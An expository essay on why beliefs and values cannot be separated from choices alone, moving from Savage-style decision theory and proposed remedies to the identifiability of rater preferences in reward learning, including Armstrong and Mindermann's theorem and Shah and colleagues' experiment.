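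In the extreme case, the money would be worthless to him after his wife's death. A bet on her survival then gives him one chance in two of a prize he can enjoy, and a bet on the coin gives him one in four. He would still bet on her survival if he thought she had only one chance in a hundred, since 0.01 is more than 0.005. He is another of Baccelli's variations on Mr. Smith, and he satisfies all of Savage's postulates, but anyone who applies Savage's method to him must conclude that he is certain she will survive.

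Aumann argued that the trouble lay in the distinction between states and outcomes. An outcome is supposed to have the same value in every state, but nothing in this man's situation meets that condition. Savage agreed that "the problem is serious", but was willing to "live with it until something better comes along". Decision theorists have since proposed several remedies, most of which need kinds of evidence that Savage's framework does not include.

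Each outcome has a definite worth if the outcomes are described more fully, so that "100 dollars with her alive" and "100 dollars after her death" count as two different things. But in Savage's framework an act may attach any outcome to any state, so the husband would need preferences about an act that gives him "100 dollars with her alive" in the state in which she has died. It is hard to know what such a preference would be. If one forbids these impossible acts, no outcome can occur in both states, and the observer loses the common prize that was supposed to make the bets comparable. Baccelli says that frameworks like this cannot express the problem, and that this inability does not solve it.

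### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

If the division into states and outcomes causes the trouble, one could try a theory that does without it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed one in the 1960s. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) introduces it to economists as a version of expected utility theory that differs in several important ways from the versions they commonly use.

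In this theory a person ranks *propositions*, according to how welcome each would be as news. "My husband recovers" is a proposition, and so are "I win 100 dollars" and "I buy the ticket". Nobody has to imagine impossible acts, and no prize has to keep its value from state to state. Each proposition $X$ has a probability $p(X)$ and a desirability $D(X)$. The desirability of "$X$ or $Y$", when the two cannot both be true, is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

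$$D(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{p(X)D(X) + p(Y)D(Y)}{p(X) + p(Y)}.$$

Here too the preferences fail to fix the probabilities. Choose numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and set

$$p'(X) = p(X)\,\bigl(c\,D(X) + d\bigr), \qquad D'(X) = \frac{a\,D(X) + b}{c\,D(X) + d}.$$

The numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ must meet three conditions. The quantity $cD(X)+d$ must be positive for every proposition, so that no probability is negative. It must equal 1 for the proposition that is certainly true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. And $ad - bc$ must be positive, so that $D'$ rises whenever $D$ does and the ranking stays the same.

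The averaging rule still holds for the new probabilities and desirabilities. Multiplying the two formulas gives $p'(X)D'(X) = p(X)\bigl(aD(X)+b\bigr)$. Under the old rule, $p(X)$ and $p(X)D(X)$ both add when two incompatible propositions are joined with "or". The new probability and the new product are linear combinations of these two quantities, so they add in the same way, and the new desirability of "$X$ or $Y$" is again the weighted average.

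For example, an employee is waiting to hear about her salary. She thinks there is a one in four chance of a rise, with desirability 1, a one in four chance of a cut, with desirability −1, and a one in two chance of no change, with desirability 0. Here $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1/2$ and $d = 1$.

| News | $p$ | $D$ | $p'$ | $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rise | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| A rise or no change | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
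| No change | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A rise or a cut | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A cut or no change | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| A cut | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

Her ranking of the news, including the tie in the middle, is the same under both descriptions, so an observer cannot tell from it which description is correct. In one, she thinks a rise and a cut are equally likely. In the other, she thinks a rise is three times as likely as a cut, but she would mind a cut three times as much as she would enjoy a rise.

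Still, this is a good deal less freedom than the rescaling in Savage's framework allows. There $q$ could be almost anything. Here the ratio of new to old probability depends only on how desirable a proposition is, so two equally welcome pieces of news keep their relative chances. With desirabilities between −1 and 1, as in the example, $c$ has to lie between −1 and 1, and the transformed probability of a rise is somewhere between 0 and one half. (With so few propositions, other assignments would fit the ranking as well. Bolker's theorem says that these transformations are the only ones when every proposition can be divided into ever finer ones.)

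The person's probabilities are unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Without an upper limit, any negative $c$ makes $cD(X)+d$ negative for some $X$, and without a lower limit, any positive $c$ does the same. That leaves $c = 0$, so $d = 1$ and $p' = p$. If desirability has a limit on either side, some alternative probabilities remain possible.

It is doubtful that anyone's desires are like that, and Savage's own axioms count against it because they force utility to be bounded. Karni and colleagues credit this discovery to Peter Fishburn. The condition certainly fails for a rater who cares only whether a chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, since no news about the game can be better than a certain win or worse than a certain loss.

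## How decision theorists restore a unique belief

Most other remedies use more evidence instead of assuming limitless desires. The bets of the paralysed man's wife reveal only the product of each outcome's probability and the worth of a dollar in that outcome, which is 0.3 for recovery and 0.9 for continued paralysis. But if her probabilities changed while the worth of a dollar in each outcome stayed the same, the change in the products could reveal the probabilities and the worth of a dollar separately. Tsakas, who reviewed the remedies in a 2022 paper, notes that they all rely on the person's beliefs changing at some point. They differ mainly in what causes the change.

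### Letting her influence the outcome

Drèze's remedy, which dates from 1961, is to study people who can affect what happens. Suppose the wife can help her husband with daily exercises that raise his chance of recovery from 10 to 40 per cent. With the exercises, a dollar promised on recovery is worth $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ to her in advance, and a dollar promised on paralysis is worth $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. An observer who knows all four products can look for the worth of a dollar in each state, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Her probabilities must add up to 1 both without the exercises and with them:

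$$\frac{0.3}{w_1} + \frac{0.9}{w_2} = 1, \qquad \frac{1.2}{w_1} + \frac{0.6}{w_2} = 1.$$

The only solution is $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$, so without the exercises her probability of recovery is $0.3/3$, or 10 per cent.

The observer needs all four products on one scale. Her bets without the exercises give only the ratio 1 to 3, and her bets with them give only the ratio 2 to 1. Many beliefs fit both ratios. To connect the ratios, the observer must see her choose between packages, such as doing the exercises with one bet or skipping them with another.

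Baccelli proves more generally that, with $n$ states, the person must be able to bring about at least $n$ linearly independent probability distributions, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If the husband might also recover partially, one set of exercises would not be enough. Baccelli also makes explicit earlier authors' assumption that the worth of an outcome in a given state does not depend on the act. If the exercises left the wife too tired to enjoy the money, $w_1$ and $w_2$ would differ between the two equations, giving four unknowns, and any belief would fit again.

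Influence is also hard to tell apart from optimism. Baccelli points out that the choices in Drèze's model are exactly those of someone without influence who considers several probability distributions and judges each bet by the most favourable one. He concludes that influence is not necessary for identifying beliefs, because the same algebra can identify the beliefs of some people who do not maximise expected utility. But he concedes that their "beliefs" may then include other attitudes, such as a dislike of uncertainty, and that the algebra still cannot identify the beliefs of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser without influence. Drèze thought one could define a probability precisely "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker", which rules out doing so for anything that has already happened.

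### Asking her to suppose

In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people how they would choose if the states had stipulated probabilities. The observer might say to the wife, "Suppose the chance of recovery were 50 per cent. How much would you pay for a ticket that pays one dollar if he recovers?" She is indifferent at the price $c$ where

$$0.5 \times 3 \times (1-c) = 0.5 \times 1 \times c,$$

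which is 75 cents. Since the odds are even by stipulation, the observer can attribute the whole departure from 50 cents to her utility, and infers that a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. Her real bet, at 25 cents, then implies a belief of 10 per cent.

Nobody can pay her according to odds that do not hold, so her answer is only a report of what she would do. Baccelli notes that economists who accept only observed choices as evidence would have to reject it. She must also fully accept the stipulated odds. If she is told to assume a 50 per cent chance but answers as if it were 30, she will offer about 56 cents. The observer will then conclude that a dollar is worth only 1.29 times as much to her after a recovery, and that she really puts his chances at 21 per cent. Her utilities must also be the same in the imagined situation as in the real one. This is another form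 of Baccelli's assumption about acts.

Karni also looked for methods that use real choices. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, he argues that Savage's probabilities can't provide a behavioural foundation for Bayesian statistics. According to Tsakas, in Karni's papers from 2011 onwards the person can receive a signal, influence the state and choose a bet, all in the same model. For his 1999 mechanism, Karni assumed that utility is bounded in each state. The belief it elicits approaches the person's true belief as the payments grow without limit. Karni acknowledged that this requires either enormous sums or hypothetical ones.

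### Watching choices as information arrives

Information changes what people believe but presumably not what they want. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) uses this to recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option. If the observer knows how the information relates to the states, choices under one information treatment are enough. Otherwise, two treatments are enough if one is strictly more informative than the other.

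Suppose a loan officer reads a credit report that the observer can't see. The report is favourable for 80 per cent of applicants who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default. She approves a loan whenever the report is favourable, and approves 65 per cent of applicants. If $r$ is the share she expects to repay, then $0.8r + 0.2(1-r) = 0.65$, so $r$ is 75 per cent. By Bayes' rule, she must think an applicant has a 92 per cent chance of repaying if the report is favourable and a 43 per cent chance if it is unfavourable. The observer can then vary the terms of the loan and see when she starts refusing, which shows how she weighs a default against a repayment. Such a method could distinguish a lender who thinks certain applicants are risky from one who dislikes lending to them. Lu lists bias in loan approvals among the applications, along with hiring and medical advice.

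This simple version assumes that the officer expects favourable reports as often as they really arrive, which is a serious weakness if beliefs may be wrong. If she wrongly thinks that only half of applicants repay, she will still see favourable reports 65 per cent of the time, and the observer will still credit her with a belief of 75 per cent. Tsakas raises a different objection, that the method needs many independent observations, but whether the paralysed man recovers can be observed only once.

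### The drug and the placebo

Tsakas's own method needs only two answers from the wife. Her husband is eligible for a trial of a new drug, in which he is equally likely to receive the drug or a placebo. She knows this but will not learn which he received. She thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of recovery with the drug and a 10 per cent chance with the placebo. The 10 per cent is what the observer wants to find out, because a placebo should leave his prospects as they were without the trial. Her beliefs about the treatment and the outcome together are:

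| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

The observer knows only the totals on the right. He asks her how likely it is that her husband had the placebo, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he does not. From the table, her answers are

$$P(\text{placebo} \mid \text{recovery}) = \frac{0.05}{0.40} = 12.5\%, \qquad P(\text{placebo} \mid \text{paralysis}) = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 75\%.$$

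Her stake in his recovery does not distort these answers. Suppose she can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if he had the placebo, on the understanding that the sale is void unless he recovers. Whether she wins or loses, she does so in a world where he has recovered and a dollar is worth 3 to her. She is indifferent when

$$0.05 \times 3 \times (1-c) = 0.35 \times 3 \times c.$$

The 3 cancels and $c = 0.125$. If the sale is void unless he stays paralysed, a dollar is worth 1 on both sides of the equation and $c = 0.75$. In her original bet on recovery, the 3 appeared on only one side.

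The observer now works backwards. Let $r$ be her overall probability of recovery, averaged over the drug and the placebo. Her two answers, weighted by $r$ and $1-r$, must average to the known 50 per cent:

$$0.125\,r + 0.75\,(1-r) = 0.5,$$

so $r = 0.4$. The probability that he has the placebo and recovers is therefore $0.125 \times 0.4 = 0.05$. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives her belief about recovery without the drug, which is 10 per cent.

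The treatment here is what Tsakas calls a *proxy*. He compares it to an instrumental variable, which econometricians use when they can't defend an assumption about the variable they care about but can defend a similar one about another variable. The method extends to more states if the proxy has at least as many possible values as there are states and the conditional probabilities are linearly independent.

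### Where the proxy method can go wrong

The crucial premise is that once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. It would fail if the drug had lasting side effects or if he had to keep buying it. Suppose that after a recovery, a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he took the drug as if he took the placebo. Her price for the first ticket then falls from 12.5 cents to 6.7, and the observer concludes that she gives her husband a 5 per cent chance of recovery without the drug, half her true figure. The observer could not detect the mistake from her choices. Tsakas shows that the observer must also take on trust that she accepts the 50 per cent figure and that a placebo leaves her original belief unchanged. This last condition is why the husband must not know about the trial, since hope alone might help him. If those premises hold, the observer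 can check the remaining one, that she thinks the drug makes a difference, because her two answers would be equal if she didn't.

When there is no trial to use, the observer can create a proxy. Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that the doctor may be a charlatan who guesses at random. The observer should tell her that half of the doctors who *predicted recovery* are experts. If she heard instead that half of all the doctors are experts, who are right 80 per cent of the time, a prediction of recovery would make her suspect a charlatan, because she thinks recovery unlikely. Her probability that this doctor is an expert would drop to 34 per cent, and the observer can't work out that figure without knowing the belief he is trying to find.

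The calculation also assumes that she reasons by Bayes' rule, and people often don't. Suppose she underreacts, treating 7-to-1 evidence for the drug as if it were only $\sqrt{7}$ to 1. Her answers become about 27 and 63 per cent, and the observer arrives at 20 per cent instead of 10. Tsakas proposes measuring the bias in a separate task, such as guessing which urn a ball came from, and correcting for it. I find this assumption more worrying than the one about stakes, because the observer can choose a proxy that nobody cares about but can't choose how the wife reasons.

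An observer who only wants to know whether she has overstated her belief needs to know that the drug helps, but not by how much. In his 2021 paper, Tsakas first asks for the belief in the usual way, by offering her a better chance at a prize for a more accurate report. He then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. One gives her both the prize and the drug for her husband, or neither. The other gives her either the prize or the drug, but not both. If the prize is worth more to her after a recovery, she will choose the first toss, which shows that her report was too high. Choosing the second would show that it was too low.

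### From the belief to the utility

Once the observer knows that the wife's belief is 10 per cent, he can divide her original products by her probabilities. This gives $0.3/0.1 = 3$ for a dollar after a recovery and $0.9/0.9 = 1$ for a dollar if her husband stays paralysed. The probabilities are now fixed, so the rescaling that made her belief impossible to find no longer works. Only a common unit and a constant for each state remain undetermined. In Tsakas's insurance example, the same step gives the ratio of 81 to 1, which might also be a reason to doubt her answers about the placebo.

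The missing constants matter because her bets still do not show how much she wants each state for its own sake. Contrary to Tsakas's 2022 paper, she may not prefer the state in which a dollar is worth more to her. A woman who needs money for her husband's care values a dollar more if he stays paralysed, but presumably still wants him to recover. To learn how much she wants his recovery, one would have to see what she gives up to make it more likely, as in Drèze's approach.

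### What a rater would have to do

These methods were not designed for people who compare trajectories, so applying them to raters is an inference. The chess rater who prefers the clip in which the agent captures a queen, for instance, may like captures or may only think that they win games.

Drèze's method would require her to have some influence over the result. For example, she could take over the game when the clip ends, and choose between clips with that in mind. This would not help with a misread board, since she can't influence what a recording already contains.

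It is easier to stipulate the probabilities, by telling her to suppose that the agent has an even chance of winning from the end of either clip. If she cares only about winning, her preference should disappear. If she likes captures for their own sake, she should still pick the capture 88 per cent of the time. But she has to set aside her own assessment of the position, which a strong player may find difficult.

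Lu's method would have her judge many similar pairs, with and without a computer's evaluation of the position. It would also require that her choices vary because her information varies, whereas the logistic rule treats that variation as error.

The proxy could be a coin toss that decides whether a stronger program takes over from the agent after the clip. The developer would ask how likely it is that the program took over, given that the game was won and given that it was not. If draws matter to her, there are three outcomes, so the proxy needs at least three possible values. She must also not care who played once she knows the result, which is doubtful if she has views about how the agent should play. Ben likes to see the robot in cell 1, so he cares about the route as well as the treasure, and he would therefore care about a proxy that changes the route.

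A rater who is paid to watch chess may not need any of this, because a dollar is probably worth the same to her whether or not the agent wins. An ordinary bet on the result would then reveal her forecast. The problem is harder when the agent handles the rater's own money or health. Either way, the developer has to collect more than comparisons. Even with a forecast, the developer can separate the rater's liking for captures from her wish for the agent to win only if the rater also compares clips without captures, which show how much a given chance of winning is worth to her.

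## Why any values can fit a rater's judgments

The rescaling that hides a wife's belief in her bets works on trajectories too. A chess rater who watches a clip $h$ has to imagine how the game will go on. Let $b(c \mid h)$ be the probability she gives to a continuation $c$, and let $u(h,c)$ be what the clip followed by that continuation is worth to her. If she goes by expected utility, her score for the clip is

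$$S(h) = \sum_c b(c \mid h)\, u(h,c).$$

Suppose the agent captures the queen in the clip. One rater thinks it then has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and a win after a queen capture is worth 5 to her. Another thinks the chance is 50 per cent, and such a win is worth 2 to her. If both value every other result at 0, both score the clip at 1, because 0.2 × 5 and 0.5 × 2 both equal 1. The developer can't tell from their rankings of this clip which beliefs and values each rater has.

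As with bets, the rater's judgments stay the same if one replaces the beliefs $b$ with any $b'$ that are positive on the same continuations and changes the utility from $u$ to $bu/b'$. One can choose a different $b'$ for each clip, so learning a rater's beliefs about one clip would not help with the next. An observer of bets could find each product of probability and worth by changing the prize in one state at a time, but by comparing clips, the developer learns only the sum of the products.

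### One reward function for every clip

Most models of reward learning avoid this problem by assuming that a single reward function applies to all segments. A win is then worth the same after a queen capture as after a quiet move, apart from any reward for the capture itself. It is also worth the same whether the rater sees it in the segment or only expects it. The corresponding assumption for bets is that utility is state-independent.

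It is enough in the chess example, where the developer shows the rater one finished game that the agent won and one that it lost. If her choices imply that she values the win 5 points more than the loss, then a score of 1 for the capture clip means she gives the agent a 20 per cent chance of winning. Finished games with and without captures would show whether she also likes captures for themselves.

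But the assumption does not guarantee an answer. Ann and Ben, the two raters who watched the robot in the corridor, each have a single reward function, yet they choose A over B equally often. Longer clips might not settle the matter either if they all started in the same cell. Ann scores cell 1 at 4 because she wrongly thinks it is next to the treasure. Suppose we lower that forecast to 0.5, add a reward of 3.5 for entering cell 1, and subtract 3.5 for leaving it. A clip that enters cell 1 and ends there keeps its score, because the new reward replaces the lost forecast. A clip that passes through cell 1 also keeps its score, because the two changes cancel. Only clips that start in cell 1 change, and they all drop by 3.5. Comparisons between clips with a common start therefore can't show whether Ann has a false belief about cell 1 or values arriving there.

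This is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds to the reward the change in some function of the state from one step to the next. (The example ignores discounting within the clip.) To rule it out, the developer needs comparisons between clips that start in different states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes more generally that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the kinds of pairs that raters have seen. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under some further conditions, comparisons among all possible segments are enough to recover a reward function that agrees with the rater's goals.

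The effect of the assumption also depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the whole history of the game, "a win after a queen capture" and "a win after quiet play" are different states, and a single reward function can give them 5 and 2. The assumption is therefore a constraint only if the developer has already decided which differences between histories don't matter to the rater.

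Economists face the same problem when they infer what people want from their actions over time. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) consider a corridor with five cells and two actions, and a person with only one reward function and one set of beliefs. An observer can measure five choice probabilities, one for each cell. Rawat and Rust count 56 unknowns, made up of the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to.

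Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. That assumption doesn't help if the aim is to find people's mistakes. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis players that makes assumptions about values instead. It assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, restricts the form the beliefs can take, and infers what the server believes about where to aim.

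*Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2021) identifies both preferences and beliefs from choices without assuming that the beliefs are correct. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the result for problems with a final date requires that rewards and transition probabilities stay the same over time. The approaching deadline then changes what is worth doing while the person's wants and beliefs stay fixed. If there is no final date, people must also have correct expectations about at least one part of the state. The survey also describes a study of McDonald's and Burger King in the UK, which found that Burger King had biased beliefs. Assuming unbiased beliefs would have understated how much competition between the chains affected their profits.

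### When the rater's reasoning is unknown

So far we have assumed that we know how a rater turns rewards and beliefs into a choice. But people forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone's rewards without knowing how that person reasons.

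They call whatever connects her rewards to her behaviour a *planner*. Formally, a planner $g$ is a function that takes a reward function $r$ and returns a policy $\pi = g(r)$. It includes her world model, her biases and her skill. A pair $(g, r)$ is *compatible* with her behaviour if $g(r) = \pi$. They assume the observer knows $\pi$ completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

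Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $r$, some planner $g$ satisfies $g(r) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function.

The same proof works for raters if we treat a rater's answers as her policy. Each situation is a pair of clips, and the two actions are choosing one clip or the other, so Ann's policy is her table of choice probabilities. The table is compatible with her wanting the treasure, wanting the robot to stay in cell 1 or wanting it to break down, because a planner that returns the table regardless of what she wants fits all three. More comparisons would not help, since the table already covers every pair.

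### Degenerate explanations

The planner in the proof is absurd, but ruling it out for that reason would not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any behaviour and are just as unhelpful.

| Planner | Reward function | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Wants only to do exactly what she does |
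| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Hates everything she does and always does it |

The greedy planner reproduces $\pi$ because in every state $\pi$'s action is the only one with a reward of 1. The anti-greedy planner does so because that action is the only one with a reward of −1. An agent that maximised the second reward function would copy the person, including her mistakes, while one that maximised the third would avoid whatever she does.

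Rawat and Rust show that a degenerate explanation is possible even with an ordinary planner, who looks ahead and chooses by the usual logistic rule. They set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, so an action she takes 88 per cent of the time gets $\ln 0.88$, or about −0.13. With these rewards, every state has the same future value of zero, so looking ahead makes no difference and the logistic rule gives each action its actual probability. The fit is perfect, but the rewards include her expectations about the future, so they can give wrong predictions if the transition dynamics change.

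### Why simple explanations are not enough

Scientists routinely prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument against relying on simplicity has two parts.

Let $(g, r)$ be the simplest pair compatible with the person's behaviour $\pi$. Adding the short instruction "apply $g$ to $r$" turns the program for this pair into a program for $\pi$. Other short instructions turn the program for $\pi$ into programs for the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, the instruction is "ignore the reward and return $\pi$". The program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest compatible pair, so a preference for short programs gives little reason to reject the degenerate pairs.

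The reversed reward is harder to dismiss. Let $-g$ be the planner that does with any reward what $g$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-g)(-r) = g(r) = \pi,$$

so a person who wants the opposite of $r$ and is exactly as bad at getting it as she was good at getting $r$ behaves identically. The two descriptions differ by a pair of minus signs, so their lengths are almost the same however complicated $g$ and $r$ are. A blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, gives a compact version of this argument and the one about degenerate pairs.

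Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, people will offer more for goods after thinking of a high but irrelevant number, and the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They note that judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person.

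The conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. The biases may be complicated, but they also shape the behaviour, so any program for $\pi$ has to reproduce their effects. If people's actions do come from wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for $\pi$ might contain just those parts. The indifferent pair would then have to include the reasonable pair to compute $\pi$, and would be slightly longer. The conjecture holds only if the reasonable pair contains a lot of information that is not needed to produce the behaviour, and the pair's complexity alone does not show that. The reversed-reward problem does not depend on the conjecture.

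Other measures of simplicity have not solved the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as $\pi$ itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

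### How much an agent could lose

An agent that cannot rule out any reward function may do badly whatever it does. Its *regret* is the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward its own policy earns. For every policy, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), where Tom Everitt and colleagues proved it for agents that observe a distorted version of the true reward.

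The proof uses the reversed reward again. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent act for $t$ steps. Under a reward function $r$, the best policy earns $M$, the worst earns $m$, and the agent earns $G$, so its regret is $M - G$. Under the reversed reward $1 - r$, the agent earns $t - G$ and the best policy earns $t - m$, so its regret is $G - m$. The two regrets add up to

$$(M - G) + (G - m) = M - m.$$

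At least one of them must be half of $M - m$ or more. Choosing the $r$ for which $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem.

The smallest case is an agent that can move freely between two rooms, only one of which gives reward. If the agent doesn't know which one, it can't do better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses half the available reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains this example and extends the theorem to other sufficiently rich sets of reward functions.

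The bound assumes that every reward function and its reverse remain possible, and that nothing the agent observes can distinguish them. It also concerns only the worst case. The bound no longer applies if a developer assumes that people don't generally want the opposite of what they choose. But an agent that settles on the wrong explanation can do worse than one that hedges. If it maximises $r$ when the person wants $1 - r$, it incurs the full regret of $M - m$.

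### What one would have to assume

One could question the measure of simplicity itself, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is written "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which often doesn't matter when there is a lot of data, but it matters here because the compatible pairs all predict the data perfectly and their lengths may differ by only a few symbols. A common form of the simplicity preference halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit, so a difference of ten bits would favour one pair by about a thousand to one, and which pair it favours could depend on the language.

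Armstrong and Mindermann respond by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions for building the degenerate and reversed pairs are short. This is true of ordinary programming languages, where a minus sign takes one character. However, the definition of a reasonable language already contains most of what the theorem needs. Still, someone who picks a language because it favours sensible explanations of human behaviour has not refuted them, because that choice builds an assumption about people into the language.

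The more common response is to restrict the planners. Assuming that people choose noisily but correctly rules out the indifferent and reversed planners, but the planners that remain may be the wrong ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline and expects it to take two weeks. She underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program built on the assumption that she planned correctly might infer that she wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. A program built on the assumption that she was overly drawn to immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing at night, in which case deleting her draft would benefit her.

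Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. People regularly agree about what others want and when those people are being foolish, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

They illustrate one possible source with a poker game. Alice has a full house and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could look at how she decides, we might find out whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

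Even that requires assuming that a quantity in her head represents her chance of winning. Sometimes a complete description of how someone decides is still not enough to identify what they want. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch might override what the machine wants, free it to do what it wanted all along, or change what it wants. We cannot tell which from the program, even though we know all of it.

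### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn the planner from data with only a few assumptions. They simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had positive or negative rewards. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, planned around those temptations, or overestimated or underestimated how likely they were to slip. Each type had a consistent and a noisy version, making twelve in all. The researchers trained a neural network on 8,000 examples of this behaviour to infer both how the simulated people planned and what they wanted.

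All the methods assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar grids. This does not rule out the reversed reward, since a person could act against her own goals in the same way on every grid. One method therefore gave the computer the rewards for 7,000 grids, so that it could learn the planner from those before inferring the rewards on the other 1,000. The other method, which had no known rewards, assumed that people are close to optimal. It first trained the network to plan perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the data.

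The measure of success was the share of the maximum reward an agent would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. The last two columns are for overconfident people, who overestimate how likely their moves are to succeed. Like Ann, they have a mistaken world model.

| Method | Average of all 12 types | Overconfident, consistent | Overconfident, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume people are optimal | 67% | 88% | 7% |
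| Assume people are noisily optimal | 80% | 71% | 84% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 82% | 79% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Learn both, without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but for overconfident people it did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions. Its advantage was that it didn't require knowing in advance whether the person was noisy. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the network corrected for mistaken beliefs in particular.

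The bottom row shows the theorem in practice. The version that did not assume people are nearly optimal inferred almost useless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of their moves on grids with rearranged walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Its inferred planner and rewards fitted the behaviour when combined, but the rewards were not the ones the people had.

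Shah and colleagues considered their results mixed because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the agent earned 98 per cent of the maximum for people who planned perfectly, compared with 87 per cent for the network that had learned from known rewards. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. But averaged over all twelve types of people, the exact calculation earned 72 per cent, less than either learning method, and it earned only about 9 per cent for noisy people who otherwise planned well. These were simulated people on small grids, and the simulations satisfied the assumption that everybody plans in the same way throughout. Real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

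A developer could try something similar with raters by first asking them to judge games whose goal he has set. He would learn how they tend to misjudge positions, and could then correct for those errors when they judge behaviour by their own standards. This would work only if the raters make the same kinds of mistakes in both cases.

### Actions and comparisons

Shah and colleagues, like Armstrong and Mindermann, studied people who act rather than judge, but most of the theory also applies to raters. The indifferent planner can return any table of answers. The reversed planner describes a rater who wants the opposite of what we think and always favours the clip she considers worse. The bound on regret still holds, because it requires only that the reversed reward remain possible.

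The greedy pair is harder to adapt to comparisons, because a reward for choosing clip A rewards the rater's own action and does not specify what the robot should do. The closest equivalent is a rater who counts only the rewards inside each clip, with rewards chosen to match her answers, but for some tables of answers no such rewards exist. Suppose Ann compares two zero-length clips, one showing the robot in cell 4 and the other in cell 2. A rater who counted only rewards earned during a clip would have no preference, but Ann prefers cell 4 because she expects the robot to reach the treasure sooner from there. Comparisons can therefore rule out this explanation, whereas the greedy pair fits any record of actions.

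Comparisons also reveal more than actions if the developer knows how people choose. Someone's actions in a state show only how she ranks the actions available there, so the developer never sees her compare one starting point with another. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a complete record of noisily rational actions leaves potential shaping undetermined. Logistic comparisons of whole trajectories leave open only the shaping functions that have the same value at every starting state. Much of this precision comes from the noise in the rater's choices. A rater who never made a mistake would reveal how she ranks the segments, but not how much better one is than another.

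This again assumes that raters count only rewards and follow a known rule. When the developer does not know the rule, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies, and comparisons no longer have that advantage. Ann's table then fits every reward function, just as her actions would.

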